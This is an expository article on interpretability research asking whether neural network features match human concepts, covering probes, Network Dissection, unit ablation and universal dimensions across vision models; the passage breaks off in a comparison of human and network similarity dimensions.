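# Foreign Representations in Neural Networks: Features That Match Human Concepts and Features People Cannot Interpret

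## What a network represents, and when a representation matches a human concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. As it learns, it develops representations, which are internal patterns that track some regularity in the input and take part in the network's computation. The input might be photographs, chess positions or sentences, and nobody chooses the representations. Some match concepts people already have, such as "tree", while others respond to patterns that mean nothing to the people who look at them. A representation is foreign if people currently have no adequate description of it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of networks, want to know how much of a network is foreign and whether it must remain so. The answer depends on what counts as a match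 between a representation and a human concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, found that machine-learning researchers mostly leave this vague.

### Units, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Units are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, each later layer receives the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. A layer of 512 units turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as a point in 512-dimensional space.

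Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough adjustments, the predictions are good. Nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should represent. Only errors at the output guide the adjustments, so the network can learn any internal pattern that reduces those errors. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, shoelaces, a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background colour.

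### Distributed codes

The simplest way to represent items in a layer is to give each one its own unit, such as one for oaks and another for dogs. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) called this a local representation and introduced the present form of the alternative, a distributed representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

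A layer with two units can encode an oak, a bonsai, a lamp post and a dog if it stores features (properties of the input that the network detects and can use) as directions. A local code would need four units. For example, the feature "tree" could add 1 to both units, and "tall" could add 1 to unit 1 and subtract 1 from unit 2. An oak is a tall tree, so its activation would be (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

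| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Tree score | Tall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bonsai | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lamp post | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree score is the dot product of the activation with the tree direction (1, 1): multiply the matching entries and add. For the oak that gives 2×1 + 0×1 = 2, for the lamp post 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0. The score separates trees from everything else without error, although neither unit does. Unit 1 has the same value for a bonsai and a lamp post, and unit 2 has the same value for an oak and a dog. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would conclude that this layer has nothing to do with trees. (A further feature would find no free direction left and would have to overlap with these two, an arrangement called superposition.)

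Hinton and colleagues argued that a network would end up with representations this hard to read mostly because they are efficient. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training adjusts the connections that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the network's output about gorillas and onions also shifts, without anyone writing a rule for it. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions ends up tied to the part of the pattern specific to chimpanzees.

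New concepts are also easier to add to a distributed code than to a local one, because they only require a new pattern over the existing units. Adding a concept to a local code requires a spare unit that already has suitable connections. If each of a million units is connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that any of them connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million.

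The chapter's oddest result is that units can encode a feature more accurately when each one responds to a wider range of possible features. Each unit covers a round zone in a space of possible features and switches on when the feature falls inside that zone. The accuracy *a* of *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions follows *a* ∝ *n r*^(*k*−1). Accuracy rises with radius because the code changes each time the feature crosses the edge of a zone, and a path through the space crosses more edges when the zones are large. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, at least while few features are present at once. But a unit with a larger zone reveals less about the feature on its own, even though the units together locate it more accurately. This makes a network harder to interpret one unit at a time, and the chapter concedes that a name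 is easier to attach to a single unit than to a combination of them.

Reading a feature off with a dot product assumes that the network stores it along a straight line. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find that many features behave this way. Simple linear methods detect them, and adding a feature's direction to a model's activations shifts the model's behaviour. The assumption is a good approximation, but the survey also collects counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces and features that occupy several interacting subspaces.

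### What a probe can tell

The two-unit example supplied the tree direction, but in a real network researchers have to look for it. They usually use a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher gathers inputs, labels each as tree or not tree, runs them through the network with its weights frozen, and records the activations of one layer. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from those activations alone. In the linear case it computes *w·h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, and training picks the direction *w* and the offset *b*. For the four objects above, training would give the direction (1, 1) and a cut-off halfway between 0 and 2. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015 studies of word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced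 the linear probe for examining a deep network layer by layer, and reported that the network's classes become steadily easier to separate with depth.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the layer, but it cannot show that the network uses it. As Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the network and the probe separately, and once the researcher has recorded the activations, the network's own task plays no part in the procedure.

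*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds *i* + *j* + *k*. The output copies the third unit and does not depend on the other two. A probe recovers *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, even though deleting that unit would not change the output.

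Something similar happens in networks that nobody rigged. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information probably came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison, probes reached only 60 to 63% on networks that started with random word vectors.

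A probe can also score well by memorising its examples, in which case its score is little evidence about the network. Belinkov reviews a check for this by Hewitt and Liang, who scrambled the labels and trained the probe again to see whether it still scored well.

Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property, so probes can only test for properties people have already thought of. This is a more basic difficulty for finding foreign representations. Freiesleben similarly argues that a related technique, which derives a "concept vector" from images people have sorted by concept, cannot discover which non-human concepts a model relies on, because someone would first have to supply examples of them.

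### Three tests of a match

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In the loosest sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. In stricter senses, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, be in a usable format, or actually be used by the system. Baker and colleagues don't rank these senses, because they serve different projects. But the loosest sense is too weak for matching a network's features to human concepts. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and a brain cell that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture all at once.

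A stricter standard, which will serve for the cases to come, consists of three tests:

1. The response test: the feature responds to instances of the concept, and not to other things.
2. The behaviour test: changing the feature changes what the network does, in the way the concept predicts.
3. The generalisation test: the feature carries over to new cases as the concept does.

Response and behaviour correspond to the two conditions in Freiesleben's account. For Freiesleben, a human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. Having a concept involves two abilities. The first is recognising what it applies to, as when a person with the concept "metro" can tell that it covers the systems in Munich and London. The second is using it, as when a child who has learned addition solves sums she has never met before. A part of a network that becomes active whenever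 a cat appears has, at most, something like the first ability. Testing whether it also plays the concept's role means removing or altering the part and checking whether the network gets worse at tasks involving cats in particular. Freiesleben points to cases in which researchers removed units with a seemingly clear meaning and the network performed almost as well as before. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) derives similar requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, on which concepts apply to things in the world and also act as causes and effects in thought.

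Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the behaviour test to BERT, an early language model. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. Then they measured how well the model still predicted words. Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing this information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Probes identified coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, and erasing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property reduced word prediction accuracy.

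Elazar and colleagues mention a less surprising explanation for the phrase result, which is that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last one. The method is also less informative about fine-grained properties. Erasing the labels for grammatical relations between words required removing 738 directions and reduced word prediction accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so the drop is weak evidence that the model uses those relations.

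The features a probe reads may not be the ones the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized language model, and split the model's activations into about 16,000 finer features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False". The model had been instructed to answer falsely, and the deletions did not make it more accurate, but the shift is what one would expect if they had removed evidence of truth.

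Deleting the direction a probe reads cannot show whether a network needs that information, because the layer may hold another copy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer that stores a quantity *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), with a probe that uses the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), so the information is still in the layer. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy but doesn't change if they use the second. In 58 of 60 runs on small networks, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after such a deletion. When Jiang instead kept deleting directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 3%. The behaviour test therefore needs the more thorough erasure that Elazar and colleagues used, though even that leaves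 any information stored in a nonlinear form.

A feature can pass the tests of response and behaviour on a narrow set of inputs and still be the wrong feature. Freiesleben imagines a collection of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A direction that separates basketballs from the rest might stand for "basketball" or for "orange". Testing it on another orange object would show which. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a real case, in which probes that seemed to have found truth in a language model did badly on negated sentences, even when their training had included other negated sentences. The probes had found something that tracked truth in the training sentences but not in the new negated ones. (The probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined comes from later work designed to handle negation.) A feature that fails on some new inputs may still partly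 match the concept. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned some of the concept of addition, and there is no reason to hold networks to a higher standard.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. If a supposed tree feature responds to a lamp post, it may be a tree feature making an error, or a feature that correctly detects tall, thin, upright things. The response alone can't show which, because the correlations are the same in both cases. It can help to look at how the network uses the response and at what else activates the feature. But the second interpretation is always possible, so a feature that fits a familiar concept poorly may sometimes be an accurate representation of a concept nobody has named.

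### Three kinds of foreignness

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural human description. They observe that most interpretability research looks for concepts that have one. Concepts without such a description can be foreign for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a network represents an ordinary concept in an unfamiliar code. For example, it might store a person's age as two numbers, the remainders when the age is divided by 7 and by 11, so that 40 becomes 5 and 7. Neither number looks like an age, but together they identify any age from 0 to 76. Someone who works out the scheme fully understands the representation.

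An unnamed concept is content that people lack but could learn. The sweater texture may be one. Shoppers have never had a reason to notice it, but with enough examples they might learn to recognize and name it. The set of unnamed concepts changes over time. Freiesleben notes that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and now children learn it. Freiesleben also speculates that the concepts useful for pure prediction that people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

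An inexpressible distinction would be one that no human concept could capture, however long people studied it. An example would be a boundary between two sets of images that depends on thousands of pixel values at once, has no shorter description, and could not be taught to a person through examples. Whether such distinctions exist is in dispute.

Whether a representation is foreign is separate from whether it is mistaken. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The classifier relied on the wrong feature, but snow is a familiar human concept.

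The three tests give different results for each kind of foreignness. An unfamiliar code fails them while researchers look at single units or along the wrong direction, and passes once they read it correctly. An unnamed concept fails against every concept people now have but could pass against a new one. An inexpressible distinction would keep failing, so at any given moment researchers could not tell it from an unnamed concept that nobody has learned yet. Researchers can show that a representation is expressible by translating it, which means describing in human terms what it stands for, in a way that predicts how the network uses it. A failed attempt at translation is much weaker evidence that the representation is inexpressible.

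## Units for trees in image networks

The simplest place to look for a human concept is a single unit. In the two-unit example, neither unit stood for "tree", and if real networks used codes like that, inspecting their units would be pointless. But in the 2010s, researchers kept finding units in image classifiers that seemed to respond to one kind of thing, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a score for how well a unit matches a concept, and this became the best-known method for matching the two.

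### Scoring a unit against a list of concepts

The method needs images in which people have already labelled the contents. Bau and colleagues merged several collections of such images into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

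The networks in the study were convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Such a unit produces a coarse map of where it responded and how strongly. Network Dissection runs every Broden image through the network, collects a unit's maps, and finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It then enlarges each map to the size of its image and highlights the regions above the threshold. Finally, it compares the highlighted pixels *M* with the pixels *L* that have a given label, using a score called intersection over union:

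IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

The score is the number of pixels in the whole image set that are both highlighted and labelled, divided by the number that are highlighted, labelled or both. The unit receives the label with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so that the unit highlights 5,000 of them. Trees cover 20,000 pixels, and 3,000 of the highlighted pixels fall on trees. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, and the score is 3,000 / 22,000, or about 0.14. The highest possible score here is 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25, because the unit highlights so few pixels. About 960 highlighted pixels on trees would be enough to pass the 0.04 cut-off. This is nearly ten times the number expected by chance, but about four-fifths of the unit's strongest responses would still be to something other than trees. The label "tree"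 therefore means that trees were the best match on the list, which is much weaker evidence than passing the response test in the previous section.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement in a version of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, that was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Raters found a clear meaning in 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. They accepted the method's label for 71% of those, or about 138 units, just over half of the layer. In the same check, they accepted descriptions written by people 91% of the time. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels for the units they could interpret.

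*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that 114 of the 194 units responded to objects, although the training labels named only scenes. The training task affects which concepts appear. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs developed many texture units but almost no colour units, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

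### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions in a layer's activations do. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random directions match equally well. Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them without losing information. In the two-unit example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would line one up with "tree" and the other with "tall". In AlexNet, rotation instead reduced the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit by 80%. So training had lined up many concepts with individual units, at least roughly.

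When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on top of a rotated layer, the network was almost as accurate as before, classifying 51.7% of scenes correctly, against 51.9% with the original layer. A rotated layer is therefore a clear example of an unfamiliar code, and a unit-by-unit search would miss most of what it holds. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's activations, also reduced the number of concepts that matched units. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the technique makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

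### Switching off the trees

A good overlap score shows only that a unit's responses coincide with trees. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, tested what units do in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate images. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and it is trained to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. Its units act before the picture exists, so a unit whose map matches the trees in the finished picture cannot be detecting them, but it may be helping to produce them. Researchers can test this by setting the unit to zero and running the rest of the generator as usual.

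Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a generator trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the 512 units in one of its layers by overlap with trees and switched off the top 20. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings did not change, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the generator now drew the walls and windows behind it, so it had apparently computed parts of the scene that the original picture did not show.

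Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to trees. The units that best match trees also differ somewhat from the ones that matter most for drawing them. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues searched directly for the units with the largest effect on trees, and switching those off removed more trees than switching off the units with the highest overlap.

Bau and colleagues also forced units on. Activating 20 door units added a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the building. Activating the same units in the sky or on a tree added nothing. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. The researchers guess that a conference room is defined by its chairs, so the generator never learned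 to leave them out. If so, failing to remove an object by switching off its units is not always evidence that the units are mislabeled.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels "tree" and "door" describe more than a correlation, because the effects were specific to the labelled object. The effects for doors also depended on whether a door belonged in that location.

### What a fixed list of labels misses

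Many units in the same kind of generator had no such clear meaning. Bau and colleagues asked five to nine people to describe each of 512 units in a generator of living-room images, using one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these and missed 47. One of those it missed responded to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, which is a familiar concept but wasn't on the list.

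People did not agree on the remaining 311 units, about 61% of the layer. Some may stand for unnamed concepts. But a unit that is part of a distributed code would look just as confusing, and it is hard to describe anything complicated in one or two words.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) connects the problem of missing labels to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation in a limited set can still be false, because the set may not include the true one (a "bad lot"). Network Dissection picks the best match from its list of concepts, and the right concept may not be on the list. A longer list helps only with concepts that somebody thought to add, and probes have the same limit.

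People could look at the highlighted regions without using the list, as in the living-room check. Räz argues that this runs into another problem, which the philosopher W. V. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference, because the same region of an image fits many descriptions. Where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Bau and colleagues found such a case in the GoogLeNet network, where one unit responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. In another case, the method labelled an AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines".

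As with the orange basketballs, only a picture that fits one description but not the other could settle such cases. Räz suggests combining several methods and using synthetic images, but thinks this would only partly solve the problem. Räz also allows that some internal patterns match no human concept, either because they represent nothing or because people cannot grasp what they represent. Network Dissection gives such patterns low scores, but it also gives the letterbox unit a low score.

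### Whether interpretable units matter more

Even a correctly labelled unit might not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in several classifiers was for one output class:

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. They then deleted units and measured how much the network's error grew. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.095). In a classifier of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers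 accounted for most of this effect. In a larger classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, selective units again mattered no more than others.

If selective units are easy to interpret, then easily interpreted units were no more important to accuracy than confusing ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for output classes, not for features in general. This matters for trees because a perfect tree unit in a scene classifier would be active for parks, forests and ski resorts, so it could have a low selectivity score.

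Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a version of AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene, they deleted a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

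The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16, another scene classifier. The four units most important for telling ski resorts from other scenes, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on that task from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene types barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). The units that best matched a concept also tended to be important to many classes.

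I find no real contradiction between the two sets of results.

 By the behaviour test, losing "bed" should hurt bedrooms, not accuracy in general.

### Testing labels in current vision models

Newer methods often use a language model to write labels instead of choosing them from a fixed list, then check each label on new images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the check is needed. The images that most strongly activated one unit in ResNet-18, an older classifier, suggested two labels. New images matching "curly dense coat" activated the unit at a rate of 0.98, but those matching "small round beards" did so at a rate of only 0.26. *LINE* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an image generator edits the labelled object out of a photograph. Removing a volcano reduced the activity of a unit with a matching label to nearly zero, and removing a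 steam train did the same for another unit.

The outcome depends on how strict the check is. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units. A label was confirmed if at least 80% of matching web images activated the unit. But the unit labelled "field" was active for 94% of field images and also for 75% of other images, so it hardly passes the response test. The scores can also be unreliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that many common scores did not change after massive changes to the labels.

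Many researchers have moved from studying single units to studying the features found by sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to split a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a small pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the images generated for each of 100 random units shared a concept. The units averaged 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, and sparse autoencoder features scored substantially higher.

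Researchers still have no agreed way to measure whether such a feature matches a concept. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each feature and then predict from the label where the feature would be active in new images. They validated the resulting score in a user study. The standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another.

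Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built the kind of synthetic test that Räz had called for. They made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the features matched to "striped belly" became active when the stripes were present. They tested features from CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision models. The existing measures they examined did not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights, but theirs did. Autoencoders with more features matched the human labels better, partly because a larger pool contains more chance matches, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed.

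## Comparing 162 vision networks

The studies so far each looked inside one network or a few, and a tree unit in a single network could be an accident of its training. But if almost every network that learns from photographs develops a tree feature, the photographs or the tasks must favour it. A universal dimension is a component of a representation that reappears in many independently trained networks. If universal dimensions were also the ones people understand, researchers could look for foreign representations among the dimensions that only one network has. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 vision networks. They found that universal dimensions are largely the ones people understand, but that the dimensions people can't interpret contribute just as much to which images a network treats as similar.

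### Fifty dimensions per network

Ninety-nine of the networks were convolutional, 51 were transformers (a design in which every patch of an image can exchange information with every other) and the rest had other designs. Some had learned to classify photographs, some to match photographs with captions, and some to do tasks that need no labels, such as working out how an image had been rotated. Mahner and colleagues ran each network on the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer.

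They could not compare these activations number by number. The layers differ in size, and unit 7 of one network has no counterpart in another. Instead, they described each network by how similar it makes any two photographs:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²)

Here *z*ᵢ is the activation for photograph *i*, ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ is the distance between two activations, and *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 when two photographs have the same activation and close to 0 when their activations are very different. This gives a table of almost 500 million similarities for each network. Rotating a layer's axes hid most of the concepts in AlexNet from a unit-by-unit search, but it does not change this table because all the distances stay the same.

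An algorithm then compresses *S* into a smaller table *W*, with one row per photograph and 50 columns. It tries to make *W* multiplied by its own transpose as close as possible to *S*, without using negative entries in *W*. Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, show how strongly each photograph belongs to it.

Suppose there are three photographs and two dimensions. A grey dog has loadings (1, 0), a red parrot (0.7, 0.7) and a red car (0, 1). The reconstructed similarity of two photographs is the dot product of their loadings, which is 0.7 for the dog and the parrot, 0.7 for the parrot and the car, and 0 for the dog and the car. Someone who looked at the photographs with high loadings on each dimension would probably name the first dimension "animal" and the second "red". Requiring loadings to be non-negative makes the dimensions easier to name, because each one can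 then only add to a similarity.

The choice of 50 columns is somewhat arbitrary, but Mahner and colleagues also tried between 10 and 200, and the main results held.

### Scoring how often a dimension reappears

Every dimension is now a list of 22,248 loadings for the same photographs, so dimensions from different networks are comparable. The agreement between two of them, *w* and *w*′, is their squared cosine similarity:

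(*w* · *w*′)² / (‖*w*‖² ‖*w*′‖²)

The agreement between two dimensions equals 1 if their lists of loadings are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive loading in both. For each pair of networks, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of their 50 dimensions that gives the highest total agreement. Without the one-to-one rule, a single broad dimension in one network could match several dimensions in another. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks.

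Since loadings are never negative, even unrelated dimensions agree somewhat. If two dimensions each load equally on a random half of the photographs, they will share about a quarter of the photographs and score 0.25. If each loads on three-quarters, they will score 0.56. Broad dimensions would therefore look universal by chance. To correct for this, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the order of the photographs in one network's table, which destroys any real correspondence but keeps each column's breadth, and calibrated the scores against the agreement that remained.

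The corrected scores of the 8,100 dimensions ran from almost 0 to 0.54. A score of 1 was unattainable because repeated runs of the factorisation on the same network typically agree only to 0.84. The most universal dimension reached 64% of that practical maximum. Most networks (80%) had dimensions in both the top and bottom quarters of scores. Photographs of cluttered scenes gave a similar ranking of the networks (a correlation of 0.81).

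### What people saw in the dimensions

Online raters then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic (grouping objects by kind, such as animals or food), visual (grouping them by properties such as colour and texture), both, or neither. They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions semantic or both. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

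A typical rater agreed with the majority label only about two-thirds of the time, but a second measure that didn't use raters supported the same conclusion. A dimension that groups photographs by kind of object should have similar loadings for all 12 photographs of a dog, while the loadings of one that responds to a green background should vary among them. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, about 71% was within them.

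The uninterpretable dimensions are candidates for foreign representations, but the label "neither" doesn't distinguish between kinds of foreignness. Some of these dimensions may be unnamed concepts, while others may be familiar features encoded in an unfamiliar way, since the method cannot recover features stored in superposition, as Mahner and colleagues acknowledge.

To test whether these dimensions were minor, Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the network's similarity table. Within a typical network, the correlation between this loss and universality was only 0.08. Knowing that a dimension is shared by other networks, and probably easy to name, therefore barely helps predict how much of the network's similarity structure it carries. A description that listed only the dimensions people understand could leave out a large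 part of how a network arranges images.

However, this claim is about the similarity table, not about what the network does. Like the information a probe reads, the uninterpretable dimensions may be important to the network's decisions or have little effect on them, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two.

### Which networks have more universal dimensions

The average universality of a network's dimensions was unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet across 101 networks (a correlation of −0.04) and to its number of weights across all 162 (0.08). Architecture made no statistically significant difference among 64 networks trained on the same task, and neither did the size of the training set.

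Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. I think the training task matters more than this suggests. Some of the comparisons were small, such as six networks against six, so they could have missed real effects. The task also mattered a great deal in one set of networks with the same architecture and training images. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simple image-processing tasks such as removing noise had the fewest. Universality averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 for all the groups in this set, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full collection, presumably because each network had learned only one narrow task.

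Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74). They were better, too, at predicting human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Splitting each network's dimensions in half gave a more direct test. The more universal half predicted 42% of the human choices and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The universal dimensions are closer to human judgement, but they don't reproduce it very well on their own.

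### A comparison with human brain scans

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already used a different method to find a link between universality and biological vision. They analyzed principal components, which are directions in a layer's activations ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A component counted as universal if a linear model could predict its values from the activations of other networks, and as brain-like if a linear model could predict them from functional MRI scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

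They did this for more than 200,000 components from three sets of networks that differed in one respect at a time. In every set, most components were found in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain scans, while a small minority were both universal and brain-like.

| What differed between the networks | Networks | Components | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, controlling for rank |
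|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The last column is more informative because it controls for a component's place in the order. Components far down the order capture tiny variations, which are hard to predict from another network or a brain, and this alone would make universality and brain similarity rise and fall together. When Chen and Bonner added the control, the correlations shrank by between 40% and a little over half, leaving a real but moderate link.

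The shared components reflected the meaning of the images. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the second-to-last layers of the networks trained on different tasks, and compared how similar the images were on those components with how similar their written captions were. The correlation was 0.37, against 0.00 for the 100 least universal components. Keeping only the networks' five or ten most universal components also barely reduced their overall similarity to the brain.

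Chen and Bonner found that universal components tend to have high variance, which seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation in the 162 networks. Most of the difference probably comes from the methods. Principal component analysis keeps every direction, including thousands with almost no variance, and those are rarely universal. The 50-column factorisation keeps only dimensions that help to reproduce the similarity table, so the correlation leaves out the negligible ones.

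### Similar labels for different dimensions

A dimension that people readily call "animal" may still not match their concept of an animal. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, gave people and a network the same task and compared the dimensions behind their answers. The human data were 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three photographs, drawn from photographs of 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, an image classifier, the researchers generated 20 million choices by finding which two of three photographs had the most similar activations and counting the third as the odd one out. They then fitted a small set of non-negative dimensions to each collection of choices, which produced 68 for people and 70 for the network.

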